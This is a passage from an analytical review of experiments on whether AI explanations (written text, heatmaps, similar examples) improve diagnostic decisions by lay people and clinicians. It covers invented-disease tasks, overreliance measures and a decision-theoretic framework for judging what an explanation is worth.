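Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people did about 12 points better with written explanations than with heatmaps, and about 9 points better than with similar photographs. People seem to have accepted poor written explanations more easily than poor visual ones. That helped them here because the AI was right, but it is a bad habit for someone who has to decide when to trust an AI.

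### Did physicians resist the AI's mistakes?

The second experiment had 153 primary care physicians and a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, with the help of a list of 445 skin diseases. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time. (On the four diseases of most interest, the AI's balanced accuracy in testing was only 48%.)

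The physicians ranked the right disease first 11.5% of the time when working alone and 33% of the time with the AI. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them from it.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. Physicians who were right about one case in nine had little accuracy to lose, and a physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis kept the same score. The lay people had only two answers to choose from, so switching to the AI's wrong answer always lowered their score.

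The physicians also made limited use of good advice. When the AI was right, they put its diagnosis first in at most about four in ten cases, assuming that all their correct first answers came from those cases. They were more willing to list it as a possibility, since the right disease was among their three answers about 60% of the time. This could be because experts are cautious and check advice against their own knowledge, or because of a general reluctance to replace a first answer.

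Because the two groups had done different tasks, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This is the study's best evidence that expertise matters, since the students and physicians did the same task.

However, one of the measures behind this finding mixes deference with lack of skill. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and more students than physicians fit that description (*p* = 0.037). But each person saw only two or three cases with wrong advice. A physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would have about a three-in-four chance of getting all of those cases wrong and being counted as deferential. Someone who knew less dermatology would have an even higher chance.

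The same problem affects a finding about the lay people. Those the researchers classified as deferential had been less accurate before seeing the advice (65.8% against 72.5%). Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. The gap is 0.8 of a photograph out of 12. To qualify for the other group, people had to be right about at least one of the two photographs the AI got wrong. Many of them had probably been right about it from the start, which could account for much of the gap.

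Physicians improved most with the plain diagnosis and least with written explanations, the reverse of the order for lay people. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that clinicians performed best without an explanation. The 8-point difference was not significant (*p* = 0.27), so it is safer to say that explanations did not clearly help them. Written explanations may have had a different benefit, since physicians who saw them were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. This pattern was much weaker without the AI.

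### Seeing the AI's answer first

Participants in both experiments made two decisions about each photograph. In half of each experiment's conditions, they made their own diagnosis and then reconsidered it with the AI's advice. In the others, they saw the advice before their first decision and then reconsidered with it hidden.

The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for either lay people (*p* = 0.65) or physicians (*p* = 0.57). The share of lay people who counted as deferential was about 8 percentage points higher on average when they saw the AI first, but this was not significant either. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in the group with written explanations, which amounts to three or four people because the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions.

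Xu and colleagues call their results clear evidence for having clinicians diagnose first, and their abstract says that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Swaroop and colleagues got a similar result with the alien prescriptions when there were no timers, finding no significant effect of whether the advice came before or after a first answer.

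*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites the skin study as evidence that deference depends on both the user and the task. The task may matter more here. In another experiment, trained participants showed some deference on a task that made it easier to see.

### When the advice and the explanation disagree

*Fool Me Once?* studied 85 medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to question the AI but might still use its help. Each participant read 80 X-rays in four sets of 20. The AI's advice came alone, with a written explanation, with a heatmap, or with both. Participants believed that a different AI advised them on each set, but a single model supplied all the advice.

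The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time. The same model produced the diagnoses and the written explanations, and it had learned to write the explanations from real radiology reports.

Three radiologists judged whether the advice was right and separately rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can be correct when the advice is wrong. For example, it might describe a shadow that really is on the X-ray but has a different cause. The researchers divided the explanations into a less correct half and a more correct half, which gave four combinations:

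| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | Revealing: the errors in the explanation can expose the error in the advice | Misleading: true statements make a wrong diagnosis convincing |
| **Right advice** | Confusing: errors in the explanation cast doubt on a right diagnosis | Convincing: true statements support a right diagnosis |

The match matters because readers use the explanation as evidence about the advice. This helps them reach the right answer in the "revealing" and "convincing" cases, where participants who saw both text and a heatmap were about 6 points more accurate than those who saw the advice alone. In the "misleading" and "confusing" cases, it points them to the wrong answer, and heatmaps lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Improving the explanations alone would not solve this problem, because a more accurate explanation of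 a wrong diagnosis made people more likely to accept the diagnosis.

Averaged over all the X-rays, the four conditions did not differ significantly, so reporting only the average would have hidden both effects. The average also depends on the cases, which the researchers chose so that explanations at every level of correctness were well represented. They note that wrong advice generally comes with less correct explanations. In ordinary use, the correctness of the explanation might therefore match that of the advice more often than in the experiment, and explanations might help more.

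Written explanations on their own did the most harm. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7 points less accurate than those who saw text and a heatmap, and 6 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap. In the "misleading" cases, they agreed with the AI 10 points more often than people who saw no explanation. Yet 78% of participants ranked the AI with written explanations first or second out of the four. They thought the AI with heatmaps was less accurate, although it was the same model.

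Fluent text misled these participants despite their medical training, just as it misled the lay people in the skin study. The training may have helped them with the heatmaps, because noticing that a highlighted area is unrelated to pneumonia requires some knowledge of what pneumonia looks like. The experiment had no lay participants, so it can't confirm this.

A researcher could reproduce all four combinations with Blockies. The screen might correctly list a bent spine and stretched arms but call the animal healthy, or it might give the right diagnosis but list symptoms the animal doesn't have. Participants could interpret such a case only if the tutorial had covered it. Clinicians also have to judge statements that nobody prepared them for, using whatever they happen to know.

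### Radiologists with heatmaps

The best evidence that an explanation can help clinicians is an experiment by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They randomly split 113 American radiologists, who averaged 13.5 years of experience, into two groups. Both groups saw the same 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion, and the same AI score from 0 to 100, but only one group saw a heatmap as well. This design isolates the effect of the explanation, unlike the experiments with alien prescriptions.

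The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to X-rays with and without lesions:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of lesions found + share of clear X-rays recognized)

It was 79.1% without the heatmap and 83.8% with it. The difference of 4.7 points has a standard error of 1.8, so the true benefit could plausibly be from about 1 to 8 points. The radiologists with heatmaps did not take longer.

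The radiologists with the heatmap and those without it both found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole benefit came from the clear X-rays. Based on the formula, radiologists correctly judged about 68% of these to be clear without the heatmap and 77% with it. That is about four fewer false alarms per radiologist over the 43 clear X-rays. The lay people judging moles also benefited mainly by making fewer false alarms.

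Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help radiologists both accept correct predictions and reject incorrect ones. Radiologists with heatmaps did follow more of the correct predictions (82.1%, compared with 72.4% for those without), but they rejected fewer of the incorrect ones (50.8%, compared with 57.7%). In their discussion, the researchers give both effects as the main reason for the improvement across their experiments, but the radiologists' results support only the first.

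This apparent rise in overreliance, from 42% to 49%, is not reliable evidence of harm. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about only five of the 50 X-rays, so the groups differed by about a third of an X-ray per radiologist. The study does show that experts can benefit from an explanation without getting better at catching the AI's mistakes, perhaps because they only needed a reason to trust an AI that was usually right.

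Studies of dermatologists have had mixed results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), with 116 clinicians, found that explanations increased trust and confidence but not accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) compared the same 76 dermatologists with and without explanations. In the published version, accuracy rose by 2.8 points with explanations, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Explanations helped 34 of the dermatologists, but 20 did worse with them.

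### When lay people can check the explanation

Senoner and colleagues also tested heatmaps on a non-medical task, the only one they gave to both experts and non-experts. In the experts' version, 48 Siemens factory workers looked for defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Workers also rejected 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions with heatmaps, compared with 86.4% without them.

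The researchers then repeated the task with workers on Mechanical Turk, expecting them to benefit less because they did not know the products. The Mechanical Turk workers' balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers, so their lack of expertise reduced the benefit only a little.

This is probably because the factory task gave participants the knowledge they lacked. The screen showed a picture of a faultless product beside each one they inspected. Someone who has never seen a circuit board can compare the highlighted spot in the two pictures and see that a part is missing. A chest X-ray comes with no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs, so the reader has to remember what healthy lungs look like.

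### A familiar disease and an unfamiliar one

Lay people also have some medical knowledge, and they know some diseases much better than others. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence—Driven Symptom Checker*, tested whether familiarity with a disease affects how they respond to explanations. They showed 750 healthy people a video of a chatbot that asked about symptoms and suggested a diagnosis of either migraine or temporal arteritis, a little-known inflammation of arteries in the head.

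The chatbot gave either no reason for the diagnosis or one of three explanations: how much each symptom had contributed (input influence), an appeal to other people (social proof), or a counterfactual explanation.

The researchers then asked participants how much they trusted the explanation. For migraine, trust did not differ detectably between the four conditions (*p* = 0.65). For temporal arteritis, there was weak evidence of a difference (*p* = 0.09). Woodcock and colleagues conclude that explanations affect trust little when people already know the disease, and more when they need the information.

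This is plausible, but the two *p*-values don't establish it. The result for temporal arteritis misses the usual significance threshold, and a value of 0.09 for one disease and 0.65 for the other doesn't show that the explanation's effect differs between them. Showing that would require a direct test of whether the effect depends on the disease.

The comparison between diseases is clearer. Trust differed significantly between migraine and temporal arteritis with input influence (*p* = 0.001), social proof (*p* = 0.049) and no explanation (*p* = 0.006). The difference narrowly missed significance with the counterfactual explanation (*p* = 0.053). So the disease affected trust even without an explanation. Familiarity may be the reason, but the diseases differ in other ways. For example, temporal arteritis can cause permanent blindness, which might make people want more evidence before they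 believe the diagnosis.

Researchers could use invented diseases to separate familiarity from severity. They could teach participants about two equally serious diseases, but show each person many cases of one and few of the other. In a standard invented-disease task, the disease is new to everyone, so the results apply only to unfamiliar diseases. If Woodcock and colleagues are right that the choice of explanation matters most for unfamiliar diseases, those results would overstate how much it matters for common complaints.

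Woodcock and colleagues also advise caution in applying findings from psychology experiments about aliens to real symptom checkers, because people judge explanations by what they already know. They note that the participants were often students or people selected for their reading ability, whereas about one in seven people in the UK would struggle to read a medicine label. Laboratory studies tend to find that people prefer simple explanations, but some studies in natural settings have found that people are more satisfied with complex ones.

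The study measured trust and did not ask anyone to make a medical decision. The chest X-ray experiment showed that people can prefer the explanation that misleads them most.

### Whom does an invented-disease participant resemble?

Participants diagnosing Blockies most closely resemble lay people judging moles. Like them, they have just read a list of visible features and practiced on a few examples, and they have no earlier cases to compare with the one on the screen. If the resemblance holds, a written explanation would make them more likely to accept the AI's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. Nobody has tested this with Blockies or Lindsay Syndrome.

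People prescribing medicines for aliens have a treatment plan to check the AI against, just as the Mechanical Turk workers had a picture of a faultless product. They may therefore be better at using an explanation to catch errors than a patient who reads a chatbot's diagnosis at home with nothing to check it against.

Neither kind of participant is much like a clinician. Medical students and doctors who are not specialists in the task are the most similar to these participants, because they also have incomplete knowledge and can be misled by a well-written argument. But they have seen other patients and have ideas about which symptoms cause which, as the clinical psychologists did about real mental disorders.

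The evidence does not show how much this knowledge protects them. None of these experiments gave lay people and clinicians the same medical task with and without explanations. The comparison of students with physicians suggests that experience reduces reliance on the AI. But among 61 dermatologists, the benefit from explanations was unrelated to experience (a correlation of −0.08), and radiologists who saw heatmaps rejected no more of the AI's mistakes than those who did not. The studies also differ in the kind of explanation, the difficulty of the task and the accuracy of the AI, any of which could matter as much as expertise.

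Even a well-matched comparison of doctors with lay people would leave some doubt, because the two groups differ in much more than medical knowledge. With an invented disease, researchers could assign the knowledge at random, giving some participants a five-minute tutorial and others several hours of cases with feedback. Any difference in how these participants used an explanation would then come from the training. But even the longer training would last only a few hours, compared with a radiologist's 13 years.

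## What the cases share, where they differ and what threatens their validity

Treating aliens differs from treating patients in other ways besides missing expertise. The invented-disease studies also differ from one another more than their similar stories suggest.

| Study | What the researchers invented | Participants analyzed | Rule on screen? | Explanation varied? | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
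| Gluck and Bower | Two disease names | 53 students | No, learned from cases | No AI | Diagnoses, estimated probabilities |
| Lombrozo | Planet, diseases, some symptoms | 252 students in the two main experiments | Yes | No AI | Preferred diagnosis, remembered frequencies |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Treatment plans, drugs | 217 online workers (medicine story) | Yes, as the explanation | Yes, its complexity | Time, accuracy, ratings |
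| Lage and colleagues | Treatment plans, drugs | 176 online workers (medicine story) | Yes, as the explanation | Yes, its complexity | Time, accuracy, ratings |
| Swaroop and colleagues | Treatment plans | 1,148 people in four experiments | Yes, as the truth about the alien | No, always shown with the advice | Score, time, overreliance |
| Nofshin and colleagues | Body measurements, an unnamed illness | 156 online workers | No, only weights | Yes, its kind | Correct answers |
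| Vicente and Matute (2023) | Disease, tissue samples | 565 people in three experiments | No, learned beforehand | No explanation | Errors with the AI and after it |
| Johnson | Creatures, disease, symptoms | 52 online workers | No, learned beforehand | No explanation | Accuracy, healthy trust and distrust, time |
| Vinas and colleagues | Disease, drug | 223 physicians in two experiments | No, only outcomes | No explanation | Treatment choices, rated effectiveness |

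Gluck and Bower studied how people diagnose without AI, as did Lombrozo. Of the other seven studies, three varied the explanation, and in all three the system defined the right answer. Narayanan and colleagues made half of the recommended drugs inconsistent with the alien's rules, so participants had errors to catch. But the rules were the explanation, so anyone who couldn't see them would have had to guess. In the remaining four studies, the AI could be wrong about the patient, but the researchers either gave no explanation or attached one to every piece of advice.

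So none of the nine studies compared the same advice with and without an explanation on a decision where the AI could be wrong. Even if one had, there would be several reasons to doubt that its result applies to a clinic.

### Knowledge that participants don't have

A clinician can compare an AI's reasons with what she knows about the disease. She may also have information about the patient that the AI lacks, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) includes this possibility in its mathematical account of the value of explanations. Suppose an AI recommends sending a patient home and lists his age and blood pressure as its reasons. If the clinician can see that he is struggling to breathe, the list suggests that the recommendation didn't take his breathing into account.

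People treating aliens can't use an explanation in either way, because nothing they already know can conflict with it. Experiments like this will probably underrate explanations that are useful mainly for revealing such conflicts.

Longer training could restore some of the missing knowledge about the disease, but private information about the patient is easier to restore. A researcher could show participants one symptom that the AI doesn't receive, such as the color of the alien's skin, and tell them the AI can't see it. Showing the symptom to only half of the participants would also test whether explanations are more useful to people who know something the AI doesn't.

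### Rules that anyone can check

Participants in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments could check the AI's reason against an on-screen treatment plan, but a radiologist can't check a reason this way when reading an X-ray. If explanations help people catch errors mainly by showing them where to look, the plan will make explanations seem more useful than they would be in a hospital.

How much this matters depends on an unresolved disagreement. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help people make decisions only when they can be used to verify the AI's recommendation. On that view, the alien prescriptions are close to the best case for explanations. Guo and colleagues disagree, pointing out that information can be useful without revealing the answer. For example, it can show that the AI is unreliable, which may lead people to rely more on their own knowledge.

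An experiment with aliens could help settle this. One group would see the treatment plan during each decision, while the other would learn a single plan beforehand and work from memory. Half of each group would get an explanation with the AI's advice. If Fok and Weld are right, the explanation should help the first group much more than the second.

### Symptoms that always give the right answer

Someone who reads an alien's treatment plan carefully enough can be right every time. Real symptoms are less informative, and two competent doctors can disagree about a patient without either making a mistake. An explanation of a real case may therefore need to convey how uncertain the diagnosis is, and a task where every answer is certain can't test whether it does.

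Gluck and Bower avoided this problem by having the computer draw symptoms at random, so even a perfect diagnostician would sometimes have been wrong. Vinas and colleagues also chose at random which of their fictitious patients recovered.

Researchers who copy this approach would have to change how they measure overreliance. If the AI recommends the more probable diagnosis but the patient has the other disease, a participant who followed the advice still made the best available choice. Counting this as overreliance would penalize good judgment. Researchers know the true probabilities, so they can score each choice by how likely it was to be right instead of by which disease the patient had.

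### Stakes that participants may not feel

Johnson tried to raise the stakes with a frightening story and a larger bonus, but it isn't clear that this worked. The high-stakes and low-stakes groups gave the same median rating, 5, for how important it was to diagnose accurately (*p* = 0.69). The high-stakes group took longer over each X-ray when it had the AI's advice, which Johnson takes as a sign that accuracy mattered more to these participants. But the two groups took about equally long in the first round, without AI, although they had already read their different stories. If the frightening story had made people more careful in general, it should have slowed them down in that round too.

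A researcher can reproduce the difference in severity between two clinical mistakes by deducting more points for one than for the other, but no bonus can make participants afraid of harming a patient. If a missed disease loses more points than a false alarm, she can check whether participants become more willing to diagnose the disease. If they don't, she has no grounds for calling the task high-stakes.

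Using clinicians doesn't solve this problem by itself. The radiologists and medical students who read X-rays in experiments were not treating the patients either, and their mistakes couldn't harm anyone.

### Who remains after the practice questions

Researchers usually exclude people who can't do the task or don't seem to be trying, and the share they keep varies widely. Narayanan and colleagues kept 75% of their recruits across both stories, Swaroop and colleagues 77% and 78% in their first two experiments, Nofshin and colleagues 54%, and Lage and colleagues 41%. Johnson started with 60 people, rejected seven who had finished in under 20 minutes, and lost one more to a corrupted file.

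Exclusion can distort the result if an explanation affects the excluded people differently. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an explanation raises accuracy by ten points among people who pass the practice questions and lowers it by five among people who fail. If 41% pass, the average effect on everyone recruited is

0.41 × 10 − 0.59 × 5 ≈ 1 point

The published result would be ten points.

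A stricter filter may also help explain why each additional line of explanation took less time in the second alien medicine study than in the first. In the relevant experiments, 73% of recruits passed the 2018 filter and 46% passed the 2019 one. People who pass a harder test may read rules faster, although the studies also differed in other ways.

Excluding some participants is reasonable. Researchers learn nothing about explanations from a person who clicks at random, and hospitals don't let people who failed their medical exams treat patients. But practice questions exclude people who are struggling as well as people who aren't trying. An instruction to choose a particular answer would identify many of the people who aren't trying, without testing anyone's logic. Researchers could then give those who are struggling more practice, or publish results both with and without the people who failed.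 They should also finish screening before they assign people to conditions, because if more people drop out of the group with the harder explanation, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

### An error rate that decides the result

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose how often the AI would be wrong. That choice can determine whether an explanation appears to help. For a diagnosis with two possible answers, let *a* be the AI's accuracy. Then

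accuracy = *a* × (acceptance of correct advice) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − overreliance)

Suppose that people accept 80% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice without an explanation, and that an explanation makes the advice more persuasive, raising these rates to 85% and 55%. These figures don't come from any of the studies.

| AI accuracy | People's accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Change |
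|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 73% | −1 point |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 78% | 81% | +3 points |
| 95% | 79% | 83% | +4 points |

People respond to the explanation in exactly the same way in every row. It raises acceptance of correct advice by 5 points and overreliance by 15, so it does harm whenever the AI is right less than 75% of the time:

break-even accuracy = 15 / (15 + 5) = 0.75

If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a researcher who tested this explanation with an AI that was right 70% of the time would advise against it, even though a hospital with an AI that is right 95% of the time would be better off using it.

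An experiment could easily fall on either side of this line. Johnson's model was right about 90% of ordinary Blockies but only 70% of those in the experiment. With the explanation in the example, the choice of X-rays alone would turn a gain of about three points into a loss of one.

Researchers still need enough AI errors to measure overreliance. They can include extra errors without misleading readers if they report separately how often participants accepted correct advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. Readers can then put these two rates into the formula, along with the accuracy of the AI they plan to use.

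This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI, but they might stop checking if they rarely found a mistake. Testing the same explanation at two error rates would show whether they do. The formula also needs adjusting for tasks with more than two answers. A participant who rejects the wrong drug for an alien can still choose another wrong drug, so the second term gives the highest possible accuracy, not the actual accuracy.

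### Speed and satisfaction in place of decisions

In the medicine story used by Narayanan and colleagues, participants were slower but more accurate when an explanation contained more concepts, yet their ratings hardly changed, falling by 0.02 on a ten-point scale for each additional concept (*p* = 0.70). A developer who wants a usable explanation might therefore choose a different one depending on whether they judge by speed, ratings or accuracy.

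Self-reported trust can be just as uninformative. Johnson's high-stakes participants accepted more wrong diagnoses than the low-stakes group, yet the median trust score was 3.75 in both groups.

The remedy is to measure whether people make better decisions, with a penalty for the time they take. But researchers must then set the penalties for a wrong answer and for each minute spent, which few of these studies do.

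### What an explanation is worth

Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation has no value in general, only a value for a particular decision. Researchers should therefore begin by writing down a decision problem, which has four parts:

- the actions a person can take;
- the states the world might be in;
- a utility function, which gives a score for each action in each state;
- the prior probability of each state, before anyone looks at the case.

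They also need to know how the available information relates to the states, such as how often each symptom occurs with each disease.

In one of their examples, a physician decides whether to do a biopsy. The patient either has the disease or doesn't. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't. Doing nothing scores ε, a number between 0 and 1. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected score of a biopsy is

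*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

so the physician should do one whenever *p* is greater than ε. If ε is 0.5, information about the patient is useful only when it moves *p* from one side of 50% to the other.

Guo and colleagues then imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities. The score this person could reach sets an upper limit for everyone else with the same information. They use it to define three values:

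1. **Theoretic value:** how much better the ideal decision-maker does with all the information about the case than with the prior probabilities alone.
2. **Human-complementary value:** how much better the ideal decision-maker does with all the information about the case than with only the decisions people already make without the explanation.
3. **Behavioral value:** how much better real people do with the explanation than without it.

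The first two show how much room there is for improvement. In her blog post about the paper, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends checking both before running an experiment on the explanation. If there is little room for improvement, finding no effect reveals almost nothing about the explanation.

Most explanations don't help an ideal decision-maker. A program computes the explanation from the case and the AI's prediction, so the explanation can't add any information about the patient. Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is at least as useful as another. Anyone who expects explanations to help is therefore assuming that people don't get everything they could from the case by themselves. That is a safe assumption, but researchers should be able to say what people are missing and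 how the explanation would help them find it.

### One alien as a decision problem

The prescription task used by Swaroop and colleagues fits this framework well. The actions are the five medicines, and the state is which medicine is best for this alien and which is second best. The utility is 1 for the best, 0.5 for the second best and 0 for the rest. Their papers don't need a prior, so suppose for illustration that each medicine is equally likely to be best and equally likely to be second best. Someone who knew nothing about the alien would then score, on average,

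0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30

| Information available | Best possible average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about this alien | 0.30 |
| The AI's recommendation | 0.70 |
| The symptoms and treatment plan | 1.00 |
| The symptoms, plan, recommendation and explanation | 1.00 |

The theoretic value is 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70, which leaves plenty of room for help. People who worked alone without timers scored 0.66 in the second experiment, so an explanation could add at most 0.34. With timers they scored 0.51, so it could add up to 0.49. By this measure, time pressure makes the task better suited to looking for a benefit.

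The explanation's behavioral value is unknown because nobody saw the recommendation without it. People who saw both before answering scored 0.77 without timers, which was 0.11 more than people working alone, but that difference reflects the combined value of the two.

Writing down the decision problem also makes the choice of score explicit. Counting points per alien favors careful checking, while counting points per minute favors copying the AI. When the right score is unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest analyzing a class of decision problems and looking at the worst case.

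The alien medicine experiments are stranger because the decision set, which served as the explanation, contained the only available information about what would cure the alien. A program could not have computed it from the alien's symptoms, and without it even an ideal decision-maker would have had to guess. Comparing the explanation with no explanation would therefore have shown only that people can't follow rules they haven't seen.

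People working alone were nearly always right about Lindsay Syndrome, so the task is a poor test of whether AI with an explanation beats no AI. It is better suited to testing whether an explanation can undo the harm of bad advice.

### Does the framework predict anything?

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed two earlier non-medical experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Heatmaps highlighting influential words raised their accuracy by ten percentage points, and examples of similar reviews raised it by eight. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the effects of the explanations ranged from a two-point loss to a one-point gain.

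The framework accounts for the difference. People were not good at spotting fake reviews on their own, so they had much to gain. For the product reviews, the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own judgments already reflected. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure. That is plausible, but they already knew the results, and two experiments can't show how often such predictions would be right.

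In the hotel experiment, heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised accuracy by seven points, and the confidence intervals for the real and random heatmaps overlap. People may have benefited largely because any highlighting made them read more closely. Amarasinghe and colleagues included meaningless explanations to control for this possibility, and an experiment with aliens could easily do the same by naming an intermediate symptom at random.

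A more basic objection is that an explanation may matter for reasons the score leaves out. A reader of Hullman's post gives the example of a surgeon whose AI advises against an operation because she has too little experience with it. She might operate anyway. The explanation helps her judge whether the advice fits her situation, even if her decision looks worse by the AI's measure of success. Hullman agrees that a fuller theory should cover cases in which the decision problem is wrongly specified. Invented diseases can't easily produce such cases, because the alien has no interests beyond the points the researcher assigns.

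### What healthcare studies measure

Studies with medical participants avoid some of these problems but not others. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI systems. They searched five databases in May 2024. Of the 82 studies, 75 included participants with formal medical training, such as doctors, residents or medical students. Only eight included people with personal experience of the condition, mainly patients.

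The samples were small, averaging 34.5 people. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those acknowledged this as a limitation. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider such samples too small for meaningful conclusions and recommend careful interviews instead when few participants are available.

| What the study measured | Number of studies, out of 82 |
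|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | 30 or 31 (the review gives both) |
| Performance on the task | 23 |
| Speed | 12 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Reliance | 2 |

Fifty of the studies concerned systems meant to support decisions, but only 23 of the 82 checked whether people's answers were correct. Studies that measured understanding usually did so by self-report, and 17 relied on it alone, although people tend to overestimate how well they understand.

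The figure for reliance is less alarming than it looks because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine. They classify studies of how often people changed their answers to agree with the AI as "explanation power", though some of those studies measured something close to what other researchers call overreliance.

Few of the healthcare studies isolated the effect of one kind of explanation, and only four explicitly compared different methods of generating explanations. So researchers working with doctors and patients, rather than crowdworkers and aliens, have generally not asked whether the explanation improves the decision. All seven invented-disease studies of AI do better in one respect, because they recorded what people chose or answered.

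The review can't support a direct comparison of the two kinds of study because its rules exclude most invented-disease tasks. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues removed 19 studies because the AI was simulated, as it was in the experiments with aliens and Lindsay Syndrome, and 18 because the participants had no relevant knowledge. They wanted explanations that reflect the limits of real systems, and participants who could judge those explanations. These are good reasons, but as a result, a reader of the healthcare literature could easily miss the experiments that control the AI's errors most carefully.

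### The case for a controlled task

Researchers who use invented diseases could accept most of these criticisms and still defend the method. Johnson says the Blockies are meant to make some questions cheaper to study, not to replace tests with real users and real tasks. A task doesn't have to resemble clinical work to test whether a particular mechanism exists.

Vicente and Matute found that people keep making an AI's mistakes after it is gone. To show this, they had to repeatedly give some people the same wrong label for the same kind of sample, withhold the AI from others, and know the right answer every time. A hospital could not do this with its patients. Because Vicente and Matute assigned people to groups at random, the AI must have caused the difference between the groups, even if participants cared little about tissue samples. The experiment does not measure how large the effect would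 be among pathologists.

Invented tasks also suit Guo and colleagues' framework. To calculate the best possible score, a researcher has to know how often symptoms and diseases occur together. With real chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues had to estimate this from hospital records and group similar images. Without the grouping, the estimate would have fit the records so closely that the ideal decision-maker appeared perfect. A researcher who invents the disease chooses these probabilities and can calculate the best possible score exactly.

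Controlled tasks can also rule out bad designs, but only if the cause of the failure would still be present in a clinic. In Nofshin and colleagues' study, medical training would not have helped people detect the forbidden measurement when the explanation left it out, because they could not see its weight. The slower responses to named concepts in the alien medicine experiments may not occur in a clinic, because doctors already know the terms they work with.
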